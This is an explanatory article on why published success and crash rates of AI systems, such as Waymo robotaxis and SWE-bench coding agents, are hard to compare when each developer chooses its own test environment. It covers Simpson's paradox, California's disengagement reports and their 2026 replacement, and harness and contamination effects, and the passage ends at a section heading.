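# Comparing AI systems evaluated in environments each developer chose for itself

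## Why can two published success rates not simply be compared?

An AI system's published success, failure or crash rate depends on both the system and the test, and developers usually choose where and on what tasks to test their own systems. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counts crashes in the cities it has chosen to serve. The maker of a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads, writes and tests software with little human help, chooses the programming tasks on which it reports a score. Regulators, customers and journalists compare rival developers' figures, but a developer with an easy test can report a higher success rate than a rival with a better product.

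The arithmetic behind this is simple, and statisticians have known it for more than a century. It is harder to apply to AI systems because outsiders often see the final percentage but little of the data behind it.

### What goes into a reported rate

The *system* is whatever the claim is about. For a robotaxi, that means the car, its sensors and a particular version of the driving software. For a coding agent, it means a language model plus its *harness*, the program that gives the model tools, prompts and retries. Many papers call the harness a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how loosely the field uses such words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus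 (2026) ran Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks in two harnesses, and the model solved 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. A robotaxi has no harness in this sense. The nearest counterpart is the human support around the software, such as the trained specialists who sit behind the wheel in Waymo's freeway tests.

The *operating domain* is the range of places, times, weather, speeds or kinds of use in which someone runs the system. Vehicle engineers speak of the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 in defining this as the operating conditions for which the designers specifically built a driving system. Waymo's domain included freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).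 A coding agent also has a domain. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public test, takes its tasks from issues filed against popular Python projects, so a score on it covers repairing existing Python code but not, for example, building a phone app from scratch.

The *task mix* of a test is the share of each kind of task or condition in it. Waymo's mix of freeway and street miles changed three times between May and November 2026. The company paused freeway driving in May after several cars drove into stretches closed for construction, and resumed it in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It stopped again in November (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*). A single crash rate for that year would blend all of these periods. Task mix also differs between coding agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues,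 2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of those from GitHub Copilot, while new features made up 52.5% of those from Claude Code.

*Exposure*, the denominator of a rate, is the number of opportunities for the event, such as miles driven by a robotaxi or tasks attempted by a coding agent. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drove, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates from the regulator's data alone (Goodall 2024, *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*). Exposure also affects how precise a rate is. Pinna and colleagues analysed 2,252 pull requests from the agent Devin but only 139 from Claude Code, so a rate calculated for Claude Code is likely to be less precise.

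Finally, the *outcome rule* defines what counts as a success or a failure. One robotaxi company might count every contact with another object, while another counts only crashes that set off an airbag. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent passes a task if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Pinna and colleagues instead counted a pull request as a success if the project merged it, though they note that merged code can still contain bugs.

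### The formula, and a case where the better system reports the lower rate

Suppose a test contains n kinds of task. The reported rate R is then

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each w is the share of one kind of task in the test, and the shares add up to 1. Each p is the fraction of tasks of that kind on which the system succeeds. The same formula holds for crashes, with w as the share of miles driven in one kind of condition and p as the crashes per mile in that condition. A developer that chooses its own test chooses every w. Only the p terms depend on the system, and they also depend on the outcome rule and on how hard the tasks within each kind are.

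Take two developers whose tasks come in two kinds, easy and hard.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy tasks in its test | 90% | 30% |
| Share of hard tasks in its test | 10% | 70% |
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 40% | 50% |
| Reported rate | 85% | 63.5% |
| Rate on an even mix | 65% | 72.5% |

A's reported rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. B's is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. B does better on both easy and hard tasks, but a reader who sees only the totals will conclude that A is far ahead. Recomputing both rates for a test with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, a simple case of standardisation, gives 65% for A and 72.5% for B.

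B would lead on any shared mix of tasks, not only an even one. If a share h of the tasks were hard, A would score 90 − 50h and B would score 95 − 45h, so B's lead would be 5 + 5h points, ranging from 5 if every task were easy to 10 if every task were hard. On B's own test, A would have scored only 55%. The published gap of 21.5 points in A's favour is therefore the 30 points A gains from its easier test minus the 8.5 points by which B outperforms A on B's test. Published rates can mislead even when the tests differ less than these do. If 10% of the tasks in A's test are hard, A reports the higher rate as soon as more than about 22% of the tasks in B's test are hard.

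This is an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the observation to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, and the name to a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The entry's examples include early Covid-19 data, in which Italy had a higher overall fatality rate among its cases than China, but China had a higher rate within every age group. The ages of people with recorded cases must have differed between the two countries to produce this result.

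A reversal cannot happen if both systems face the same mix of tasks. It also cannot happen if the worse system's best subgroup rate is below the better system's worst, because an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates. A and B meet neither condition, because their mixes differ and A's 90% on easy tasks is well above B's 50% on hard ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites simulations in which full reversals appeared in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. This is only partly reassuring, because developers do not choose their test conditions at random, and a difference in mix can considerably inflate or shrink a gap without reversing it.

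Pinna and colleagues examined 7,156 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects merged 82.1% of the documentation changes and 66.1% of the new features, so an agent whose users mostly want documentation has a large advantage. OpenAI's Codex had an overall acceptance rate of 77.9%, compared with 61.6% for Devin. Devin had the higher rate for changes to software tests, 64.7% to 59.6%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Codex had the higher rate for bug fixes, 83.0% to 45.6%, and that difference was significant. Task mix therefore can't explain all of Codex's overall lead, but nobody could have known that from the two overall rates.

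### Where a gap can come from

A gap between two published rates can have five sources, and several usually operate at once.

The systems may really differ. This is the explanation most readers reach for, and sometimes it is correct.

The two environments may differ in their operating domain, their task mix or the difficulty of the tasks within each kind. Goodall notes that before November 2022 drivers used Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, almost exclusively on freeways, so Tesla's quarterly comparisons of crash rates with and without Autopilot also compared different types of road. The results may also cover different periods. When Pinna and colleagues kept only the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active, Codex's lead over Devin shrank from 16.3 points to 11.9. The harness counts as part of the environment when the observer wants to compare language models, but as part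 of the system when the observer wants to compare finished agents.

The counting rules may differ. In January 2023 Tesla revised its past reports, removing duplicates, invalid mileage records and events in which no airbag or other active restraint had deployed. Goodall compared the old and new figures and found that, for the same driving, the Autopilot crash rate fell by 10.8% for one quarter and rose by 12.7% for another. A coding agent's success rate depends heavily on how the rule treats repeated attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one agent, which ran the open model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies also differ in what their equipment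 logs and what the rules oblige them to report, and that those differences can look like differences in performance.

Chance can also make success rates differ. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything, and the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across configurations. Some variation remained even when they set the model to always pick the most probable next word. Runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and small differences grew into different strategies for solving the task. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, which fit inside that spread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the size of this spread will not be the same everywhere, so evaluators need to measure it for their own tasks. Small samples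 add further uncertainty. With 139 pull requests, the standard formula gives Claude Code's 71.9% a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, a range that includes the overall rates of Codex, Cursor and Copilot.

Finally, developers choose which results to publish. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, even if each model's score is an unbiased estimate of its true ability, because luck helps determine which model ranks first. The same happens when a developer tests several versions of a system, or one version several times, and reports the best result. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs in one harness, and its best run reached 26.4%. Publishing only that run would have raised the reported score by 2.5 points without any change to the system.

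### Three questions that two rates might answer

People compare two published rates to answer different questions. A researcher tracking progress may ask which system is better on a common mix of tasks. A customer asks which is better in the customer's own setting. A regulator may ask whether each system is acceptable where it runs.

In the example above, the researcher and the customer get the same answer because B is better on both kinds of task. Their answers could differ if B were better on only one. Suppose a third developer, C, has a system that succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. On an even mix, C scores 64% and B scores 72.5%. But a customer with only 5% hard tasks would do better with C, which would succeed on 94.6% of them overall, compared with 92.75% for B. The two systems have the same success rate when about 13% of the tasks are hard.

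Language models often change places in a ranking when the tasks change. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compared a leaderboard's overall ranking with its rankings for separate kinds of prompt. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of pairs of models swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. A ranking based on someone else's mix of tasks may be nearly useless to a customer who needs a model for a narrow range of tasks.

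Whether a system is acceptable is another separate question, because the answer does not depend on how its rivals perform. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway service across the country but, as Anderson reported, kept carrying passengers on city streets. The department made its decision without comparing Waymo with other companies, so Waymo could have been the best freeway driver in the industry and still have been barred. Lin and colleagues observe that safety standards such as UL 4600 also address whether a single system is acceptable, not how it compares with others. A hospital that needed 99% reliability would have to reject A, B and C, while a programmer who checks every change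 by hand might accept any of them.

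## What did California's disengagement reports reveal about rival self-driving companies?

For about a decade, the best-known figure for comparing self-driving cars was the number of miles they drove between *disengagements*, occasions when the software stopped driving because it had failed or because a human needed to take over for safety. Companies that tested in California had to report their disengagements every year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published the reports. Journalists used them to rank the companies, although the companies, outside experts and the DMV warned that the numbers were not a sound basis for ranking. In April 2026 the DMV replaced the reports with other measures.

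### What companies had to report

California passed a law in 2012 that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads, and the DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014. A company had to register each car and driver with the state, train the drivers and carry $5 million of insurance, as Autoblog (2014) reported. In 2018 the DMV began allowing tests with nobody in the driver's seat.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives the legal definition of a disengagement. Switching off the autonomous mode counted if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For a car without a driver, the second condition was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required the switch-off. It did not count if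 a driver took over only because the day's testing had finished.

Each report gave the miles driven in autonomous mode, the number of disengagements and the reasons for them. Companies had to report disengagements only when driving under a testing permit, not under the deployment permit they needed to charge passengers. They could also leave out tests on private roads, on test tracks, in simulation and in other states, as a DMV spokesman explained in Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* (The Verge, February 2020).

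### How the reports became a league table

The reports for 2016 covered the year to the end of November. Twenty-one companies held testing permits, but only 11 filed reports, and some of those said only that they had not tested on public roads, according to Fortune (2017). Waymo drove 635,868 miles with 124 disengagements, or one every 5,128 miles. Delphi, a car-parts supplier, had 178 in 3,125 miles, or one every 18 miles. By this measure Waymo was almost 300 times better. *California Robot Car Disengagement Reports Show Technology Not Ready for Safe Deployment*, from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, publicised both figures to argue that the technology still needed a human behind the wheel, rather than to rank the companies.

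Press coverage more often compared the companies with each other. For 2019, the DMV received 60 reports covering about 2.88 million miles (California DMV, 2020). Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) opened with the figures for Waymo and Cruise, which was then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. Hawkins's article gives the mileage and disengagements of several more companies, and the last column below is calculated from those figures.

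| Company, 2019 | Autonomous test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 10,685 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 6,476 |
| Nuro | 68,762 | 34 | 2,022 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 63 | 120 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 95 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 26 |
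| Tesla | 12.2 | 0 | no disengagements |

Baidu, the Chinese technology company, reported more miles per disengagement than Waymo, and Tesla reported no disengagements at all. Neither company drove far enough for its result to mean much. Baidu had only six disengagements, so the 95% confidence interval for its true figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, a range that includes both Waymo's and Cruise's figures. Tesla's only test that year was one demonstration run around its Palo Alto headquarters. A car that disengaged every four miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing that run without a disengagement.

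A year later Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reported 29,944.69 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520.34 for Cruise, and called the two companies "the leaders in the clubhouse". These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. At roughly one disengagement every 29,000 miles, a company that drove a million miles would record only about 34. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 17% in either direction, which is more than the 5% gap between Waymo and Cruise.

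### Why the ranking failed

Baidu's figure for 2019 was 700 times Lyft's, a difference too large to be due to chance. Some of it may well have been real. But the companies also drove in different places and counted disengagements differently, and the reports gave no way to remove those effects.

Most of Waymo's Californian testing in 2019 took place around its campus in Mountain View, a Silicon Valley suburb. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, and Zoox said that most of its miles came from the city's downtown. Where a company tests can greatly affect its reported disengagement rate. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles on city streets and once every 50,000 miles on freeways. A company that tests only in the city would report 1,000 miles per disengagement. If it moved 90% of its testing to freeways, it would report about 8,500 with the same software.

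Cruise also attributed its crash record at least partly to testing almost entirely within San Francisco. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, a reposted *Car and Driver* article from 2018, found that Cruise had driven 26% of the state's autonomous test miles over the reporting year but had been in 21 of the 27 crashes. That was one crash every 6,300 miles, compared with roughly one every 62,000 for everyone else. Cruise's explanation is plausible, but outsiders couldn't test it because the companies did not report their miles by type of road. In two months of that year, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements, so a low disengagement count did not guarantee a low crash count.

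The definition left room for judgement. A test driver who takes over usually prevents whatever was about to happen, so somebody has to decide afterwards whether safety required the takeover. In an article that Consumer Watchdog reposted, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies self-driving cars, said he would want to know how bad the avoided outcome had to be before Waymo counted the event. Companies also had a lot of discretion over when their drivers should intervene, so a company that told them to take over at the first doubt could report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, even if its software was better and its testing safer. By 2021 the blogger Brad Templeton was complaining, in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, that each team had its own definition and that the numbers had become almost meaningless.

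The causes companies gave for disengagements were no easier to compare. Lawyers at the firm Fenwick objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* that companies had no guidance on how to word them. Aurora traced a quarter of its 142 disengagements in 2019 to a single software problem, which it then addressed. That is useful to know about Aurora, but hard to compare with other companies' totals unless they sorted their causes the same way.

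The reports also left out testing outside California. In early 2020 Waymo had permits for 153 cars in the state and an estimated 600 cars in and around Phoenix, Arizona. Commercial service later became a much bigger omission, because disengagement reports did not cover driving under Waymo's deployment permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly. All companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Leaving out commercial driving could even make a successful company look worse, since moving its most reliable routes into commercial service would leave its newest and hardest driving as a larger share of what it still had to report.

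The best-known criticism came from Smith, who told Hawkins in 2020 that comparing companies' rates was "worse than meaningless: It creates perverse incentives". He said he would look good if he registered in California and never tested, and even better if he drove plenty of easy freeway miles there and did his real testing somewhere else. Tesla's 12.2 miles came close to the first strategy, whatever the company's reasons were. The second is harder to detect because a company may have good reasons to test in Arizona. Smith wanted companies to publish summaries of their testing with detail and context instead, but none had done so at the time.

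### What the reports were good for

A year before he collected these complaints, Hawkins defended the reports in *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, calling them the public's best glimpse into how companies tested. Almost no other state required anything of companies testing on its roads, and the safety reports that companies voluntarily sent to the federal government were mostly marketing. California at least collected figures every year from companies testing on its public roads, under one legal definition, even if companies applied it loosely.

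The reports were also more useful for following one company than for comparing two. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that Waymo had about eight disengagements per 10,000 miles in 2015 and two in 2016. Later figures work out at about 0.8 in 2019 and 0.3 in 2020. A fall of more than 95% in five years is far too large to be luck. It probably reflects better software, because counting rules and choice of roads probably vary less from year to year within a company than they do between companies. They can still change, though. Cruise had 43 disengagements in the first half of 2019 and 25 in the second, which suggests progress only if it drove about as many miles, on similar streets, in both halves.

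The DMV's spokesman told Hawkins that nobody should use the reports to compare companies or draw broad conclusions about what the technology could do, because permit holders had different goals and tested in different ways, places and conditions.

### What replaced them in 2026

The California DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, after a process that began with a draft in August 2024. The industry had collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, arguing that other measures were more closely connected with safety. The DMV agreed in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, writing that disengagements often happened for discretionary or routine reasons and did not necessarily mean that the driving system had failed.

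The companies that asked for this change were the ones the old figures had embarrassed, but their argument was sound. The DMV wrote that the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, whereas the legal definition covered only failures and safety needs. If the regulator described the rule so much more broadly than the definition, companies could easily have interpreted it differently from one another.

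The new measures, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* and in companion rules for commercial deployment, are these:

| Measure | What counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Companies testing with a driver; in deployment, only makers of cars that rely on a human as backup |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely | Companies testing or deploying driverless cars |
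| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Companies that are testing |
| Miles travelled | Miles that each car drives in autonomous mode on public roads | Companies testing or deploying |

Companies report monthly on testing and quarterly on deployment. Under either kind of permit, they must also send the DMV their federal crash reports. The DMV set the braking threshold to exclude harmless and even prudent braking, which might mislead the public if counted. Braking is worth tracking because 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, according to a study that the State Assembly's paper cites.

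### Which faults the new rules remove

The new system's clearest improvement is that it covers commercial driving, which the old one left out. Waymo now has to report the miles and immobilisations of its passenger service. Coverage is still incomplete, because companies have to report hard braking only in testing. Makers of privately owned cars may also leave out the time and place of each event.

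Descriptions of causes should also improve. For each system failure, a company must choose a cause from a fixed list that includes software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users, then explain the event in plain language. The company still chooses the category, but outsiders can at least count the failures in each one.

The counting rules set numerical thresholds for hard braking, so two companies with accurate sensors should count the same event the same way. Companies must still use judgement to decide what counts as a system failure. Suppose every component is working, but the software starts to pull into a gap that is too small and the test driver brakes. One company might call this a failure to drive reliably, and another might call it a precaution. The rules do require companies to report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have ended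 harmlessly, which partly answers Smith's question about how bad an avoided outcome must be.

The definition of an immobilisation leaves out a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on after advice from a remote assistant. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The State Assembly's paper notes that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not have counted as immobilisations. The reporting requirements make the definition less clear, because they list a command from a remote assistant among the ways a company may have moved an immobilised car.

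The new measures also make some companies impossible to compare directly. Companies that test with drivers report system failures, while those that test without drivers report immobilisations, and one count can't be converted into the other. Nobody can extend the old record of a single company such as Waymo either, because none of the new event counts measures quite the same thing as disengagements.

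Smith's strategy of never testing now has a drawback. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of ordinary passenger cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and must meet mileage requirements again before deployment. The deployment miles must come from the operating domain where the company intends to offer its service, so a company that wants to serve downtown San Francisco can't qualify entirely on empty freeways. But it still decides which domain to apply for, and it can do its most difficult testing in another state without reporting it.

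That free choice of domain is the biggest remaining fault. Reports of system failures, immobilisations and hard braking must include coordinates, so an outsider can work out what kind of road each event happened on. But the rules require only a total mileage for each car, broken down by permit type during testing. An outsider can't calculate separate event rates for freeways or downtown streets without the mileage for each.

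This also distorts the hard-braking figures in a new way, because only events on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more count, but the mileage total includes every road. Suppose two companies' cars both brake hard once every 1,000 miles on these faster roads, but the first company does 20% of its driving there and the second does 80%. The first will show one event per 5,000 total miles and the second one per 1,250, so the first will look four times better although the cars are equally good. The braking and mileage reports both identify the car, so an outsider who knew that a company kept particular cars in particular areas could partly correct for this. However, companies don't have to operate that way.

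The DMV can now change a company's domain itself by restricting where, when and in what weather its fleet drives. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit. On 11 November 2026 it added the freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Any comparison of Waymo's immobilisation rates before and after that date will mix the effect of losing freeway miles with any change in its software's performance.

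The DMV has written criteria for deciding whether two driving domains are comparable. Makers of self-driving trucks may count some testing in other states towards a California permit if the conditions there are sufficiently similar to California's in road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings. The DMV does not apply these criteria to the figures of rival companies, and it would need miles broken down by the same conditions to do so.

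## How much of an AI agent's reported score comes from the developer's test setup?

Robotaxi companies test on different roads, but developers of coding agents often report scores on the same public tasks. Their test setups still differ because each developer usually runs the tasks itself and chooses the harness, the time limit, the number of attempts and sometimes which tasks to skip. On SWE-bench tasks, these choices have moved the same model's score by more than 20 points, although swapping one mature harness for another usually changes it by less than 5.

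### How SWE-bench works

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that a programmer has already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix, but not the tests that will judge its work. Some of those tests failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent broke something that worked. The agent gets credit only if its code passes all of these tests.

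In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced its agent Devin and reported that it had solved 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%, in a random quarter of SWE-bench. The best earlier unassisted result it cited was 1.96%. Sampling added a margin of error of only about 3 points, but the difference in harnesses was a bigger problem for the comparison. The earlier result came from a language model that received files chosen by a search program and wrote its change in one attempt, whereas Devin could run code, read the errors and try again. Cognition had shown that Devin was a much better agent, but not how much of the gain came from its language model. OpenAI's figures from August 2024 suggest how large the harness's effect could be. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% in an early search-based harness and 28.3% in a later one called CodeR.

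OpenAI also found that many of the original tasks were unfair. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them and rejected 68.3%, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests would fail correct solutions. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, from the remainder. GPT-4o's score in its best harness rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one, with no change to the model. Some of the rise may reflect an easier mix of tasks. But when OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a programmer would need, success also rose within individual groups, so a shift toward easier groups can't explain all of it.

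### Do the missing tasks matter?

Developers did not always run all 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, uses 484, leaving out 16 that do not run reliably on its computers, for instance because their tests need internet access. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI had similar infrastructure problems when it tested its earlier models o3 and o4-mini on 477 tasks. Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran the full set.

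Epoch thinks that omitting 16 tasks hardly matters. Without them, GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard would be 59.8% instead of 59.9%. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 3.2 points lower on the full set, but an effect of that size is very unlikely because at least one model on that leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16.

The same reasoning bounds the effect of OpenAI's 23 missing tasks. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks has solved about 358 of them. On all 500, it would score 71.6% if it failed every missing task and 76.2% if it solved every one. OpenAI left the tasks out for technical reasons, not because they were hard, so the real effect is probably less than one percentage point.

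*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the writer of OpenAI's earlier post on abandoning the benchmark, calls the two companies' results "inherently incomparable" because of the missing tasks. That seems too strong, but the essay also lists changes that could matter more. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a planning tool. For Claude 4 it removed the tool and switched off reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning back on. The number of runs behind each score also varied. Anthropic averaged 5 runs for Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, Google averaged 10 for Gemini 3, and OpenAI averaged 4 for o3-mini. Averaging fewer runs makes a score less precise but doesn't bias it upwards, whereas a change in tools or reasoning can shift the score itself.

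### When outsiders got a different score

DeepSeek reported that its model R1-0528 solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified, but Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that it solved 33% in Epoch AI's own run. DeepSeek had used a harness called Agentless, while Epoch had used tools from another, SWE-agent. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call those tools correctly and so failed tasks they might otherwise have solved. They report smaller gaps for other models. GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless, and a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. In a later article on benchmarking, Epoch reported that switching harnesses changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

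An outside evaluator's score also depends on its harness, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than the developer's. In February 2026 Epoch made a major upgrade to its harness, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested key models, their performance improved "significantly". Epoch's earlier setup therefore caused some of the gap between its scores and the developers' higher ones, so exaggeration by developers could not explain all of it.

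Developers' scores agree much better with independent results on tests that need no harness. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch found that developers' reported scores matched independent runs. Epoch also tried several prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's open models, and the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain with so few questions. Outsiders can sometimes match agent scores too if they use the developer's harness. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by running the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness.

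How an evaluator connects to a model can also affect its score. Evaluators often reach open models through hosting companies, and Epoch found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface instead of the older standard one. An evaluator who uses the older interface for every model to be fair may therefore put OpenAI's models at a small disadvantage.

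### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of flaws in its tests (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Many tests checked for details that the issue never mentioned. In one task, a solution failed unless it defined a function named get_annotation. Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed, but the 82 that OpenAI found make up 16% even if every task it didn't audit was sound.

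The second reason was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. The projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. Running every model in the same harness does not remove contamination, which makes it a particular problem for outside observers.

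Scores kept rising anyway. Results from the evaluation company Vals AI imply that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved about 97% of the 500 tasks, but if the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could have solved more than 84%. Perhaps some flaws were easier to work around than OpenAI's engineers believed, but memory of the published fixes probably explains part of the result. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and Cognition followed that advice in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*.

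Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review changes that agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. To allow for inconsistent reviewing, METR also showed them human fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. After that adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their test score. GPT-5's code was noticeably lower in quality than the code from Anthropic's models, so the choice between tests and human review could affect which developer scores higher. METR found little sign that the tests were too strict, because they had rejected a valid change on only one of the 27 issues it checked. OpenAI found far more such cases, probably because it audited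 only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

### The case that harnesses matter a great deal

The clearest way to measure a harness's effect is to change only the harness and keep the model and tasks fixed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) recounts an often-quoted comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Studies with more harnesses have found wider spreads, including one of 27.4 points among five harnesses running the same model.

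In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) showed how such a difference can arise by comparing two versions of one harness. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its *context window*, which fills with files, commands and error messages during a long coding task. The first version kept showing the model everything and stopped when the window was full. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the model kept repeating a failed command. Each version ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

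With a tight context window of 20,480 tokens, the second version of the harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, a gain of 17 points. Lewis did no reruns, but chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The model solved 34 tasks only with the second version and 5 only with the first, whereas chance would tend to split such tasks evenly. Three other models also solved more tasks with the second version, and one of them went from 22 to 53. But with a window of 262,144 tokens, which almost no run filled, the original model solved 102 tasks with the first version and 101 with the second. The second version helped when the first was running out of context and made no visible difference otherwise.

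### The case that they mostly do not

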